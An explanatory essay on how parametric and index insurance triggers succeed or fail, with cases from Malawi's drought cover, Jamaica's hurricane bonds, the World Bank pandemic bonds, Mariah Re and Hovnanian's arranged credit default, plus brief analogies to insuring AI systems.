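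In an invented example, a farmer earns $1,000 in a normal year and loses $600 of that when the crop fails, which happens in 15% of years. A policy pays $600 when rainfall at the local station is too low, also in 15% of years, but low rainfall and crop failure coincide in only 10% of years. The expected payout is $90 a year, and the insurer charges 1.5 times that, or $135.

| | Chance | Income without the policy | Income with the policy |
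|---|---|---|---|
| Crop fails, policy pays | 10% | $400 | $865 |
| Crop fails, policy does not pay | 5% | $400 | $265 |
| Good crop, policy pays | 5% | $1,000 | $1,465 |
| Good crop, policy does not pay | 80% | $1,000 | $865 |

The policy lowers the farmer's worst outcome from $400 to $265. An indemnity policy at the same price would leave them with $865 every year.

A farmer who cares only about the worst outcome should therefore buy no index cover at any price. A farmer who doesn't mind risk should buy none either, because the premium exceeds the expected payout. Only farmers in between have a reason to buy, and they should not buy much. With a standard utility function and moderate risk aversion (a coefficient of 2), this farmer does best with about $190 of cover, and full cover is worse than none. With a coefficient of 10, the best amount falls to about $80.

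Clarke also derives a price above which no risk-averse person should buy any cover. Let p be the chance of a loss, q the chance of a payout, r the chance of a loss without a payout, and m the premium divided by the expected payout. The right amount of cover is zero if

r ≥ p × (1 − q × m).

The policy is not worth buying if its average payout in years of loss is no more than the premium. In the example, it pays in two out of three crop failures, an average of $400 per failure, so at a premium of $400 or more it is not worth buying for anyone.

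Real policies can fail this test at much lower prices. Clarke used maize yields and weather from 31 subdistricts in an unnamed developing country, and found that no risk-averse farmer should buy cover costing more than 1.75 times its expected payout. Other researchers had calculated the ratio of price to expected payout for unsubsidised rainfall policies in India, and it was at least 1.75 for every policy.

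Field evidence supports part of the theory. In a study of Indian rainfall insurance summarised by Jensen and colleagues, Mobarak and Rosenzweig used farmers' perceived distance from the rain gauge as a stand-in for basis risk and found that greater distance reduced demand. But distrust plays a part too, and a payout can show farmers that the insurer pays even though it doesn't reduce basis risk. In *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2012) found that farmers in northern Ghana were more likely to buy again after they or people they knew had received a payout.

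### Malawi: the wrong maize

African Risk Capacity (ARC), an agency of the African Union with its own insurance company, sells drought cover to governments. Its computer model, Africa RiskView, compares satellite rainfall estimates with the water needs of a chosen crop. It uses the shortfall to calculate how many people a drought has affected and what helping them would cost.

Malawi paid $4.7 million for up to $30 million of cover for the 2015–16 season. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a highly critical report for the charity ActionAid, the policy would pay part of the response cost above $58.58 million, which corresponded to about 1.39 million people affected.

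The rains were poor, and in April 2016 the president declared a state of emergency. In May the government, with help from United Nations agencies, estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model's estimate was 20,594, so Malawi received no payout.

e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017) reports that the model's mid-season estimate had been about 2 million. It collapsed because rain returned late in the season. That rain would have helped the maize in the model, which takes 120 to 140 days to mature. But household surveys found that many farmers had switched to a variety that takes 90 days. A shorter season leaves less time to recover from a dry spell at the wrong moment, and the late rain came too late for much of this crop. Reeves puts the short-season variety at 60% of the maize planted.

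Correcting this raised the estimate to about 2 million people, above the threshold. In November, African Risk Capacity (2016) announced an amended policy and a payout of about $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, although Malawi had planned to start distributing food by August 2016. The estimated cost of the whole response was $395 million.

ARC maintained that the model was sound and only the crop data were wrong. It had checked the satellite rainfall data against Malawi's gauges, and the two agreed. Reeves blames the design more broadly. The model left out hunger caused by rising food prices or left over from the previous year's floods and drought, which helps explain why even the corrected figure was far below 6.5 million. In an interim analysis, ARC suggested that the mistake may have come from fitting the model to past droughts instead of current farming. VOA reports that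 ARC rejected ActionAid's findings.

An index can therefore fail even when the measurement is accurate and nobody cheats. The relationship between rainfall and hunger depends on what farmers plant, so a good fit to past droughts shows only that the relationship used to hold. AI insurance has the same weakness, because the relationship an insurer finds between a model's test score and customers' losses may no longer hold once customers give the model different work.

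A model this sensitive is also difficult to correct after a loss. Changing the crop in the model multiplied the number of people affected by almost a hundred, yet according to Reeves, an earlier ARC analysis had found that changing the maize variety would not be enough to trigger a payout. A government official told Reeves that ARC had first refused a review and that Malawi had to appeal to its board, while ARC denied any negotiation. Someone who can choose a model's inputs after the event can strongly influence the payout without touching a sensor, though these accounts don't prove that political pressure changed the result. Under the Colorado rainfall policies, by contrast, the published index stood even after investigators knew it was false.

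A sensitivity test before the sale might have exposed the problem. The World Bank's disaster-risk facility, GFDRR, did not begin such tests on the model until November 2016, when it also began testing how the model treated Malawi's maize (GFDRR 2017).

Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016–17 but later bought insurance again. It received $11.2 million after a drought in 2024, according to ABC News' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought*, and about $3.4 million in July 2025, according to African Risk Capacity's *Malawi Payout July 2025* (2025). e-Pact found that ARC's member governments decided each year whether to buy, sometimes after looking at El Niño forecasts. Indian insurers similarly chose when to sell by changing their sales periods.

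### Effort and risk-taking

Supporters of index insurance say that it preserves effort, since a farmer who saves part of the crop still receives the same payout. Experiments in Ghana support this. Karlan and colleagues randomly chose which farmers to offer cash, rainfall insurance (free or at a price), or both, and found that insured farmers invested significantly more in their farms. They concluded that uninsured risk was the main constraint on investment, since farmers found the money once they had cover.

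Mobarak and Rosenzweig found that rice farmers in India who were offered rainfall insurance also took more risk, moving towards varieties with higher yields but less resistance to drought. This can benefit poor farmers, who often give up income to stay safe. It does not raise the insurer's costs, because payouts depend on rainfall, which seed choice does not affect. But these farmers lose more in a drought, and if the index misses it, they bear that larger loss without a payout.

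Index cover thus seems to preserve farmers' effort, but their risk can still change. Insurance could even cause the kind of change that made Malawi's index fail, if insured farmers choose crops whose water needs differ from those in the formula. Nothing suggests this happened in Malawi, where the rural communities Reeves interviewed had never heard of the policy.

### Two-scale triggers and audits on request

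Elabed and colleagues proposed a contract to reduce basis risk for cotton growers in Mali. It pays when the average yield of a farmer's cooperative falls below one threshold and the yield of the wider district falls below another. The cooperative's yield tracks the farmer's losses better than a district average does. The district condition stops a cooperative from collecting just because it neglected its fields or under-reported its harvest.

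The second condition limits how much a cooperative can gain by manipulation. Suppose the district yield is low enough to meet that condition in 20% of years, and an honest cooperative would receive a payout in 8%. A cooperative that under-reported its harvest every year could raise its chance of a payout by at most 12 percentage points. With only the local trigger, an honest cooperative might collect in 10% of years and a dishonest one in all of them, a difference of 90 points. On a $50,000 policy, the second condition therefore cuts the maximum average gain from $45,000 a year to $6,000. The drawback is that the policy pays nothing when a hailstorm ruins one cooperative's crop and spares the rest of the district.

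*Index-based weather insurance for developing countries* (2017), a review of the field, recommends a related approach in which an institution, such as a cooperative, holds the index policy and divides the payout among its members. The members may know who lost a crop, which an outside insurer would have to pay to find out. The review also calls for public standards that cap basis risk.

Flatnes and Carter suggest letting farmers request an audit if they believe the harvest has failed but a satellite index has not triggered a payout. Someone would then measure yields in the field, and the policy would pay if the measurement confirmed the loss.

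Audits that catch every missed crop failure would fix the worst row of the example above. The policy would pay in 20% of years instead of 15%, and the expected payout would rise from $90 to $120. At the same markup, the premium would be $180, plus the cost of the audits. The farmer's worst outcome would be about $820 instead of $265, so even a very cautious farmer would have reason to buy. Audits wouldn't prevent payouts without a loss, because a farmer who has been overpaid won't request an audit.

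Malawi's household survey amounted to an audit on request, but the insurer had no agreed procedure for reviewing a decision. Reeves reports that the German government, one of ARC's main funders, publicly opposed any precedent for negotiating payouts afterwards. A contract could meet that objection by specifying in advance who may request an audit, who carries it out, how long it may take and who pays if it finds no loss. Given the doubts about India's crop-cutting data, the field measurement would still need protection from anyone with a stake in the result.

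## World Bank catastrophe bonds for Jamaica's hurricanes and for pandemics

Jamaica's $150 million catastrophe bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in July 2024 and paid in full after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. Both results depended on air pressure figures from a US government agency, which Jamaica could not influence. The World Bank's 2017 pandemic bonds relied instead on official counts of cases and deaths, which depend partly on how hard governments look for them.

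### Jamaica's trigger

Jamaica's first catastrophe bond, in 2021, provided $185 million of cover, and donors paid for it. In 2024 the government bought $150 million of cover for four hurricane seasons with its own money. The World Bank issued the bond to investors and passed the protection on to Jamaica through a separate contract with the same terms.

The trigger depends on the path of a storm's centre and the air pressure there. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 millibars (mb), and lower pressure usually means stronger winds. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) explains the design, which the country's newest bond also uses. A grid of 19 boxes covers the island and the surrounding sea, and each box has its own pressure threshold. If a storm crosses a box with its central pressure below that threshold, the bond pays at least 30% of the principal, or $45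 million in the 2024 version. The payout rises linearly to 100% as the pressure falls further. According to Artemis' *Hurricane Melissa crosses Jamaica cat bond parametric boxes at 892mb*, payouts from several boxes can add up, and investors lose all their principal if a storm's central pressure is below 900 mb in any box.

Ery and Koch classify grids like this as first-generation triggers. Newer designs combine readings from many weather stations and can give more weight to places where the sponsor has more to lose. Jamaica's grid is easier to check, but it leaves out rainfall, the storm's width and how long the storm lingers.

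Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024* puts the chance of any payout at 2.34% a year and the expected loss at 1.5%. Investors received a margin of 7%. Jamaica therefore paid $10.5 million a year, about 4.7 times the $2.25 million a year that the cover would return on average.

### Beryl, and the case for a bond that didn't pay

Beryl passed just south of Jamaica on 3 July 2024. It damaged buildings and infrastructure along the south coast and crops in several farming parishes. The prime minister declared the whole island a disaster area.

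Hurricane Beryl's central pressure was 959 mb near its closest approach and then rose to 965 mb. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* found that the storm had crossed two boxes, with thresholds of 950 and 940 mb. The fund manager Plenum, which held some of the bonds, counted six boxes, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Both concluded that Beryl's pressure had not fallen to the threshold in any box it crossed.

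Beryl still came close to triggering a payout. The box next to its track had a threshold of 960 mb. Had Beryl passed slightly further north at 959 mb, Jamaica would have received at least $45 million, even if the damage had been much the same. This jump comes from the 30% minimum payout. If payouts had started at zero, a near miss would have mattered much less.

A cliff also means that a small error in the data can cause a large change in the payout. The US National Hurricane Center supplies the pressure figures, which it describes as estimates. Artemis understood that the bond uses the track file the centre updates during the storm. Some older bonds waited weeks for a final version, which meteorologists sometimes revised. Using the early file speeds up payment, but a later correction may come too late to count. Jamaica plays no part in producing either version.

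Ahmed and Rambarran (2024) criticized the result in *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions*. They called the trigger rigid and warned that such bonds could become a "perverse transfer tool" that moves scarce public money to investors. They also noted that the 2021 bond had paid nothing either, despite considerable damage from Grace in 2021 and Ian in 2022.

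Jamaica's finance minister, Nigel Clarke, defended the bond two days after the storm. In Jamaica's Ministry of Finance's *Update on the Disaster Risk Financing Instruments* (2024), Clarke said that it was meant for a category 5 or very intense category 4 hurricane making landfall, and that Beryl's centre had stayed 45 miles south of Kingston. It would "certainly" have paid if Beryl had come ashore or kept the intensity it had a day earlier. The government had also never expected every storm to trigger every instrument. For smaller disasters it had:

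- two reserve funds, worth about $29 million together
- a credit line of up to about $295 million from the Inter-American Development Bank
- parametric policies against cyclones and heavy rain from CCRIF, an insurer that Caribbean governments set up together

CCRIF paid about $26.6 million after Beryl under both the cyclone and the rainfall policy, so the storm did trigger parametric cover, but not the layer meant for the rarest events.

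Whether the bond looks worth buying depends on which losses it is meant to cover. Under the test in the previous section, index insurance is not worth buying if its average payout in years of loss is no more than the premium. Ahmed and Rambarran count 23 hurricanes that hit Jamaica between 1950 and 2023, roughly three every ten years. If every hurricane year counts as a year of loss, the bond's average payout in such a year is about $7 million, less than the $10.5 million premium, so the bond fails the test. If only the worst 4% of years count, the average payout is about $56 million and the bond passes. The test is only a rough guide because it assumes losses of equal size, and hurricane losses vary. But the result supports the minister's defence, provided the other layers are actually available for storms like Beryl.

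### Melissa

Melissa came ashore in southwestern Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 185 mph. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) gave an estimated central pressure of 892 mb, low enough for a full payout in any box. The storm was still at about 921 mb when it left the north coast, so even if the agency had revised its estimate upwards, the combined payout from several boxes would probably have been large or a total loss for investors.

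The calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, checked Melissa's track and pressure against the contract. On 7 November, ten days after landfall, the World Bank (2025) announced that Jamaica would receive the full $150 million. *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* (You), an actuary's short comparison of the two storms, reports that the money arrived by December.

| | Beryl, July 2024 | Melissa, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
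| Path of the centre | Just off the south coast | Across the island from south to north |
| Central pressure | 959 mb, rising to 965 mb | 892 mb at landfall, 921 mb on leaving |
| Level needed | 950 and 940 mb in the two boxes Artemis identified | Below 900 mb in any box for full payment |
| Catastrophe bond | Nothing | $150 million |
| CCRIF policies | About $26.6 million | About $92 million |

The trigger worked, but the bond covered only 1.2% to 1.7% of the cost, depending on the estimate. The World Bank (2025) put the physical damage alone at $8.8 billion, or 41% of Jamaica's annual economic output. In March 2026 officials estimated the total cost, including lost income, at $12.2 billion (Jamaica Observer, 2026). A later summary, *Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica*, gives a total of just over 1.45 trillion Jamaican dollars, or roughly $9.1 billion.

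The bond was meant to supply cash while Jamaica arranged larger sums, not to provide full compensation. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa* (2026) lists $662 million available for early recovery, including the bond, and another $415 million from the International Monetary Fund in January. Over the following three years, Jamaica could draw on up to $6.7 billion from development banks and other international lenders.

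Jamaica paid about $16 million in premiums for the 2024 bond and collected $150 million. The purchase was lucky, but the payout doesn't show whether the price was fair, and neither does Hurricane Beryl.

### What an easier trigger would cost

After Hurricane Beryl, George Richardson of the World Bank Treasury answered critics by saying that a lower threshold for payment would mean more payouts, which would make the bonds less attractive to investors, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024).

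In May 2026 Jamaica bought $200 million of new cover, with a noticeably higher chance of payment:

| | 2024 bond | 2026 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any payout, per year | 2.34% | 3.86% |
| Expected loss, per year | 1.5% | 2.48% |
| Margin paid to investors | 7% | 6.75% |
| Margin divided by expected loss | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Months after losing their entire principal on the previous bond, investors accepted more risk for a slightly lower margin. The World Bank (2026) reports that they offered more money than it had first sought. Richardson's trade-off still holds at any one moment, but market conditions evidently affected the price more than the change in risk did. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because AIR modelled the first bond and Moody's RMS modelled the second, so part of the difference in risk may come from the models.

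Ahmed and Rambarran suggested a different kind of flexibility, combining physical measurements with "soft" triggers such as a government's declaration of a state of emergency. Their precedent is a World Bank credit line that already works this way. But a credit line is a loan, so a government that declares an emergency too readily has to repay what it draws, whereas it would keep the money from a bond. If a declaration alone released $150 million, the government could trigger the payout easily, and investors would charge for that risk or stay away. A soft trigger would be safer if it could only add to a payout after a storm had passed through the grid, since the government could not create the storm.

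### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017, as part of a facility that also held cash and swaps. Investors earned premiums of 6.9% or 11.5%, depending on the risk they took, according to Bloomberg's *Do Pandemic Bonds Work?*. Donor governments paid most of the cost, and any payout would go to poor countries and the organisations helping them.

The riskier bonds, worth $95 million, covered Ebola, coronaviruses and several other diseases. The safer ones, worth $225 million, covered pandemic influenza and, for a small part of their principal, coronaviruses. AIR Worldwide was again the calculation agent, but its data were now case and death counts that governments reported to the World Health Organization (WHO). The main conditions were:

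- **Deaths:** at least 250 for the first Ebola payment, with larger payments at higher totals.
- **Spread:** at least 20 deaths in a second country.
- **Growth:** the number of cases had to be still rising.
- **Waiting period:** for a coronavirus, no payment until 12 weeks after the start of the outbreak.

The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed nearly 2,300 people over almost two years, meeting the first condition many times over. But neighbouring Uganda recorded only a handful of deaths, not the 20 required, so the bonds paid nothing. The facility's separate cash fund, which did not depend on these conditions, sent money.

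The 12-week requirement delayed the payout for COVID-19. China reported the first cluster of cases to the WHO on 31 December 2019, so the 12 weeks ran until 24 March 2020. By then China alone had reported more than 3,000 deaths, and the WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic nearly two weeks earlier. AIR confirmed in mid-April that the conditions had been met, and late that month the facility allocated about $196 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. Investors in the riskier bonds lost all their principal.

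Olga Jonas, an economist who had coordinated the World Bank's work on avian and pandemic influenza, had criticised the bonds well before then. According to GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, her main complaint was that the bonds could appeal to investors only if their terms made a payout less likely. In her 2019 Nature article *Pandemic bonds*, she argued that the money would do more good in disease surveillance and basic health systems, where World Bank analyses had found annual returns of 25–88%.

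Mukesh Chawla, the World Bank's senior adviser for pandemic financing, replied in Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In on Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out* that the facility was meant to provide early, rapid funding. He said it was meant to fill the gap between the first response to an outbreak and large-scale humanitarian aid.

That is a good reason to have such a facility, but it doesn't answer Jonas's point about the terms. Money meant to arrive early should not depend on 20 deaths in a second country. The condition would make more sense in a contract that covered only international spread, with other money set aside for containing an outbreak where it starts. GlobalCapital also agreed that the bond was badly designed, but did not think this discredited the whole class of instruments.

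### Counts that depend on testing

An official count can be too low even if nobody falsifies it. Suppose new infections in a country double every week, from 400 to 800 to 1,600, but its laboratories can confirm only 300 cases a week. The official number of new cases stays at 300, so the epidemic appears to have stopped growing when it is accelerating. Limited testing can also lower the count of deaths. If 25 people die in a second country and doctors test only 18 of them, the official count cannot reach 20.

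Governments also have reasons to test less, since reporting an outbreak can drive away tourists and trade. If that would cost a country $50 million and its share of a payout would be $3 million, it gains by keeping the case count low. The second-country condition strengthens this incentive, because Uganda's tests could have released money intended mainly for Congo. No government is known to have held back tests because of the bonds, and the ordinary reasons to hold them back are much stronger.

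This weakness adds to Jonas's case for surveillance. Better laboratories would help contain outbreaks and make a trigger based on confirmed cases more reliable. Without them, the cover is most likely to fail in countries with the weakest health systems. AI incident counts could have a similar flaw, since a developer that monitors its systems poorly will find fewer failures to report.

### Whether indemnity triggers make sponsors careless

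*The choice of trigger in an insurance linked security* argues that a sponsor that cannot control the index keeps the entire benefit of limiting its own losses. The hotel with better shutters in the first section benefits in the same way.

Indemnity triggers weaken that incentive. The $200 million bond from the first section, for example, covers an insurer's losses between $1 billion and $1.2 billion. After a storm that costs $1.15 billion, the insurer could spend $5 million on checking claims more carefully and save $40 million. But the bond would then pay $40 million less, leaving the insurer $5 million worse off. With a parametric bond, it would keep the saving and come out $35 million ahead. If the insurer had to bear 10% of losses in the indemnity bond's covered range, it would keep $4 million of the saving and still lose $1 million overall.

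Götze and Gürtler (2020), in *Risk transfer and moral hazard*, test whether sponsors of indemnity bonds respond to such incentives. They say earlier empirical work had not studied this question. They distinguish moral hazard before a catastrophe, such as selling riskier policies, from moral hazard after one, such as settling claims too generously.

Comparing sponsors of indemnity and parametric bonds would not isolate either effect. An insurer with an unusual or fast-growing portfolio may choose an indemnity trigger because an index would track its losses badly, and it would look riskier even if the bond did not change its behaviour. A better test would follow the same insurers before and after they issue a bond, alongside similar insurers that issue none. Moral hazard after a catastrophe is harder to measure because few bonds come close to paying out.

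Investors may buy indemnity bonds because contract limits keep sponsors careful, or because the spread is high enough to compensate them for some carelessness. The bonds' popularity therefore doesn't show that the problem is small.

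## Mariah Re and Hovnanian: disputes over who decides that the event has happened

To settle Jamaica's bond, the calculation agent only had to compare a storm's track and pressure with a grid. Other triggers require someone to classify the event, and the parties can dispute that classification even when the basic facts are clear. In 2011, two extra pages in a storm bulletin raised investors' losses on Mariah Re, a US tornado bond, from about $12 million to $100 million. In 2018, the US homebuilder Hovnanian agreed to miss a debt payment it could afford, so that a lender could collect on contracts that paid out if Hovnanian defaulted.

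### A tornado bond weighted by place

American Family Mutual Insurance, a US insurer, sponsored two catastrophe bonds in late 2010 through a special-purpose vehicle called Mariah Re. They were the first to cover only severe thunderstorms, including tornadoes. Each was worth $100 million and had an industry-loss trigger that added up insurers' losses from a year's storms. According to Artemis' *Mariah Re Ltd. (Series 2010-1)*, a storm had to cause at least $10 million in losses to count, and no storm could add more than $300 million to the total. The riskier bond covered total counted losses between $725 million and $825 million, and the safer one covered the next $100 million.

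Property Claim Services (PCS), a firm that estimates insured damage after US catastrophes, supplied a figure for each state. AIR Worldwide, the calculation agent, then weighted the figures:

counted loss = sum over states of (payout factor × industry's insured loss in that state)

Each state had a higher factor for "metro" losses and a lower one for "non-metro" losses. Richard Sullivan, the federal judge who heard the later lawsuit, explains the rule in *Mariah Re Ltd. v. American Family Mutual Insurance Co* (2014). If a PCS bulletin named any place in a metropolitan county, even a single town, AIR applied the metro factor to the whole state's loss. Otherwise it used the non-metro factor.

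The higher factor may have reflected American Family's share of the market in cities. The plaintiff presumed that the factor allowed for heavier damage in built-up areas, but the loss estimate already included that damage.

### Two pages about Kansas

Storms crossed the Midwest from 3 to 5 April 2011. PCS's three-page bulletin listed Kansas among the affected states but named no towns there. On 2 November, PCS's final estimate put the industry's loss at $1.355 billion, including $710 million in Kansas. The next day, PCS inserted two pages into the April bulletin, listing hail sizes and wind speeds for Kansas towns, including Overland Park, a large suburb of Kansas City. AIR then applied the metro factor to the entire $710 million.

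| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Counted loss for the year | $836.6 million | $954.6 million |
| Investors' loss on the riskier bond | $100 million | $100 million |
| Investors' loss on the safer bond | $11.6 million | $100 million |

Artemis' *Mariah Re 2010-1 catastrophe bond could be a total loss* reports that AIR put the effect of the new factor at $117.4 million, which implies that the metro factor was about 0.17 higher than the non-metro one. The news surprised investors. A few weeks earlier, the fund manager Plenum had suggested that market prices already reflected all the likely losses.

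Artemis later reported that two events had changed from non-metro to metro. In the opinion, Sullivan describes only one storm and one state, and Kansas accounts for almost all of the increase.

### Why the courts dismissed the claim

Mariah Re's liquidators sued American Family, PCS and AIR in July 2013 to recover the $100 million. They alleged that PCS had added the pages after declaring its estimate final, left the April date on the bulletin, removed the original and skipped its usual email notice. They called the result a "Falsified Inception Bulletin". According to Artemis' *Mariah Re catastrophe bond payout goes to litigation*, the complaint claimed this was done to let American Family collect. American Family answered that the payment was based on accurate data (Shrestha, 2013, *Mariah Re Can't Take Back $100M Payment, Insurer Argues*).

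Sullivan dismissed the case in September 2014 because the contracts allowed what PCS and AIR had done:

- **PCS:** its contract left the area affected by a storm to its "judgment and sole discretion" and told it to try to correct errors. It promised email notices only for loss estimates.
- **AIR:** it had to use the latest bulletin available, so it could not ignore the new pages.
- **American Family:** it could withdraw money owed to it "at any time", with no exception for disputed reports.

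The liquidators also pointed to a cutoff that barred AIR from taking account of changes after 2 November. But the cutoff applied only to the industry's total loss, which stayed at $1.355 billion. Only the split between metro and non-metro had changed, and Sullivan observed that 7 is the same number whether it comes from 4 + 3 or 7 + 0. This reading follows the contract's wording, but it also reveals a drafting mistake, because the bond's payout depended on a weighted sum and the parties had fixed only the unweighted one.

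In June 2015 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in a short order, for substantially the same reasons.

No court found manipulation, but none examined the evidence for it. At this stage of a US lawsuit, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law or the contract. PCS therefore never had to explain at a trial why it added the list of towns when it did. Sullivan noted that PCS and AIR had "no skin in the game", which makes deliberate distortion less likely.

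PCS may also simply have been correcting an incomplete bulletin. The arguments set out in Sullivan's opinion mostly concern how and when PCS published the list, not whether hail hit the towns on it. If the list was accurate, the correction improved the index, and leaving it out would have saved investors about $88 million only because the bulletin was incomplete.

The contract could have prevented most of this dispute by specifying a source and a deadline for the storm's location, as it did for the total. Splitting each state's loss by county would also have removed the jump that a single town could cause. Artemis' *Mariah Re cat bond litigation appeal thrown out by 2nd circuit* reports that lawyers and deal structurers have since made the calculation clearer in bond documents. An AI policy that pays only for "serious" incidents would need equally clear terms, because whoever applies the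 label could decide the payout without changing the number of incidents.

### How a lender arranged Hovnanian's default

In a credit default swap, the buyer pays the seller a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a named company suffers a "credit event", such as failing to pay at least $1 million of debt when due. The buyer does not need to have lent the company anything.

A committee of 15 firms (ten dealers and five investors) decides whether a credit event has happened, under rules from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body. An auction then sets the payout, which is the face value of the debt minus the market price of the company's cheapest eligible bond. As with parametric insurance, nobody assesses how much the buyer lost.

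According to ISDA's *DC Review Report* (2024), credit events are meant to identify a significant deterioration in a company's creditworthiness. A missed payment is normally good evidence of that, because companies try hard to avoid default.

Hovnanian had suffered heavy losses in the US housing crash. By 2017 it needed to refinance bonds that paid 7% and 8% interest, and at first it found few willing lenders. GSO Capital Partners, a lending business owned by the investment firm Blackstone, offered a way out. Judge Laura Taylor Swain of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York describes the deal in *Solus Alternative Asset Management LP v. GSO Capital Partners L.P* (2018):

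- GSO would provide finance at below-market rates, and bondholders could exchange up to $185 million of the 8% bonds for new ones.
- A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the 8% bonds.
- Hovnanian would skip the interest due to that subsidiary on 1 May 2018, while paying everyone else.
- Some of the new bonds would pay only 5% interest and run until 2040, so that they would trade well below face value.

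Half a year's interest at 8% on $26 million is $1.04 million, just enough to pass the $1 million threshold but far too little to put Hovnanian's other debts into default. Kramer Levin's *Unconventional CDS Credit Events* points out that the low threshold in standard swaps makes this possible. Skipping the payment would have cost the Hovnanian group nothing, since the money would only have moved from the company to its own subsidiary.

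GSO had bought many swaps in advance. The 5% bonds would make them worth more, because the payout rises as the price of the cheapest bond falls. One seller, the hedge fund Solus, had sold $260.5 million of swaps on Hovnanian. At a hypothetical price of 90% of face value for the cheapest bond, Solus would owe about $26 million. At a hypothetical 50%, it would owe about $130 million.

Hovnanian held no swaps, so it had no direct interest in triggering them. GSO gave it a reason to by sharing the expected profit through cheap financing. If a fund will collect $80 million on its swaps when a company defaults, it can offer the company loans on terms that cost the fund $50 million and still gain $30 million, less the fees it has paid on the swaps. The swap sellers' payout covers the full cost of the cheap loans.

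Solus also tried to influence the trigger, by offering Hovnanian below-market loans that would go into default if the company caused a credit event. Hovnanian chose GSO because its terms were better. Both lenders were, in effect, bidding for control over whether the trigger was met. A customer insured against failures of a developer's model could offer the developer a similar deal.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

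Solus sued on 11 January 2018, alleging market manipulation. Blackstone said the suit had no merit, and Hovnanian said it had acted properly (BloombergQuint, *Hedge Fund Solus Sues GSO, Hovnanian Over CDS 'Manipulation'*, 2018).

On 29 January Swain refused to block the deal. She reasoned that an emergency order was unnecessary because money could compensate Solus if it later won. She did not decide whether the deal was manipulation.

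Robert Pickel, a former head of ISDA who testified for Solus, warned that arranged defaults could become an "existential threat" to the market. He also doubted that ISDA could stop them by changing its rules. He argued that traders need a clear test, and that a ban would require someone to judge a company's intent. Swain was not persuaded that ISDA was so powerless, since market participants had already proposed several fixes.

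In April the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said it was examining whether such deals were manipulation. Hovnanian skipped the payment on 1 May as planned, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Blackstone Unit Acknowledges Hovnanian Swaps Backlash*. But a missed payment becomes a credit event only after any grace period ends. Solus and GSO settled on 30 May. Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020) explains that the settlement waived Hovnanian's promise not to pay its subsidiary, so no credit event occurred.

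### What the 2019 repair changed

ISDA published its answer in July 2019. The *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* (2019) added a credit deterioration requirement, under which a missed payment counts as a credit event only if it directly or indirectly results from, or results in, a deterioration in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition. The change took effect in January 2020 for swaps on companies but not on governments, and more than 1,300 firms agreed to apply it to their existing swaps.

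The supplement lists signs for the committee to weigh, with no single one decisive. Hovnanian's planned default would have shown signs of both kinds:

| Sign | Hovnanian in 2018 | Counts as real deterioration? |
|---|---|---|
| A deal meant to benefit a swap holder | Swain found that the default was meant to trigger the swaps | No |
| New debt likely to be the cheapest | The 5% bonds due in 2040 | No |
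| Enough cash to pay | Yes | No |
| Only affiliates hold the unpaid debt | A subsidiary held it | No |
| Other debts fall due early | No | No |
| Trouble refinancing | Few willing lenders in early 2017 | Perhaps |

The last row matters less than it seems because the rule requires a causal link. A company can be in poor financial health and still miss a particular payment for another reason. Hovnanian's missed payment would almost certainly have failed the new test.

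The supplement also limits the gain from artificially cheap bonds. If a company issues a bond for less than 95% of its face value, an optional clause can reduce the amount that counts in settlement. A 20-year bond issued at 50% would count as 50% of face value at first and 75% after ten years. When a company swaps old debt for several new bonds, as Hovnanian did, the calculation agent divides the value of the old debt among them according to their interest rates and other terms. Under this rule, the 5% bonds would probably have counted for less than their face value.

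### The cost in speed and certainty

Before 2019, the committee mostly had to establish that a company had missed a large enough payment and that any grace period had ended. Now it may also have to decide why the company missed the payment. *CDSs get subjective* criticized the proposed change for leaving "creditworthiness" undefined and giving up legal certainty to serve the market's commercial purpose.

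Pickel's warning was partly right. The new rule does not mention intent, but the first sign on ISDA's list is whether creating a benefit under a swap was "an essential purpose" of the arrangement, so someone has to judge purpose in a disputed case.

ISDA admits that the rule can also exclude a missed payment that nobody arranged, if the cause was something other than financial trouble. A payment that fails because of a computer fault, for example, triggers the swap only if the consequences damage the company's finances. This adds some basis risk, though probably not much for lenders, since a healthy company will usually pay in the end.

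The extra delay and uncertainty should fall mainly on suspicious defaults, because the committee doesn't have to investigate and may presume that the requirement is met unless it has information suggesting otherwise. But this presumption could let a well-hidden arrangement through. Hovnanian's plan was easy to spot because the press reported it months in advance and the company described it in public filings.

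ISDA's guidance also makes a deliberate exception for some rescues of companies close to bankruptcy. Creditors who hold swaps may reject a rescue plan that would make their swaps worthless, so the company may agree to miss a payment, which lets them collect on the swaps and accept the restructuring. If the restructuring is genuine, the committee should generally treat the rescue as the purpose of the missed payment. This is sensible, but it requires the committee to judge whether the rescue is genuine or a pretext for triggering the swaps.

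The requirement works against only one of the two directions of gaming, because it doesn't prevent deals that stop swaps from paying. Solus's loan offer would have given Hovnanian a strong reason to avoid a credit event, and a rule about which missed payments count would not have prevented the offer.

### Later disputes

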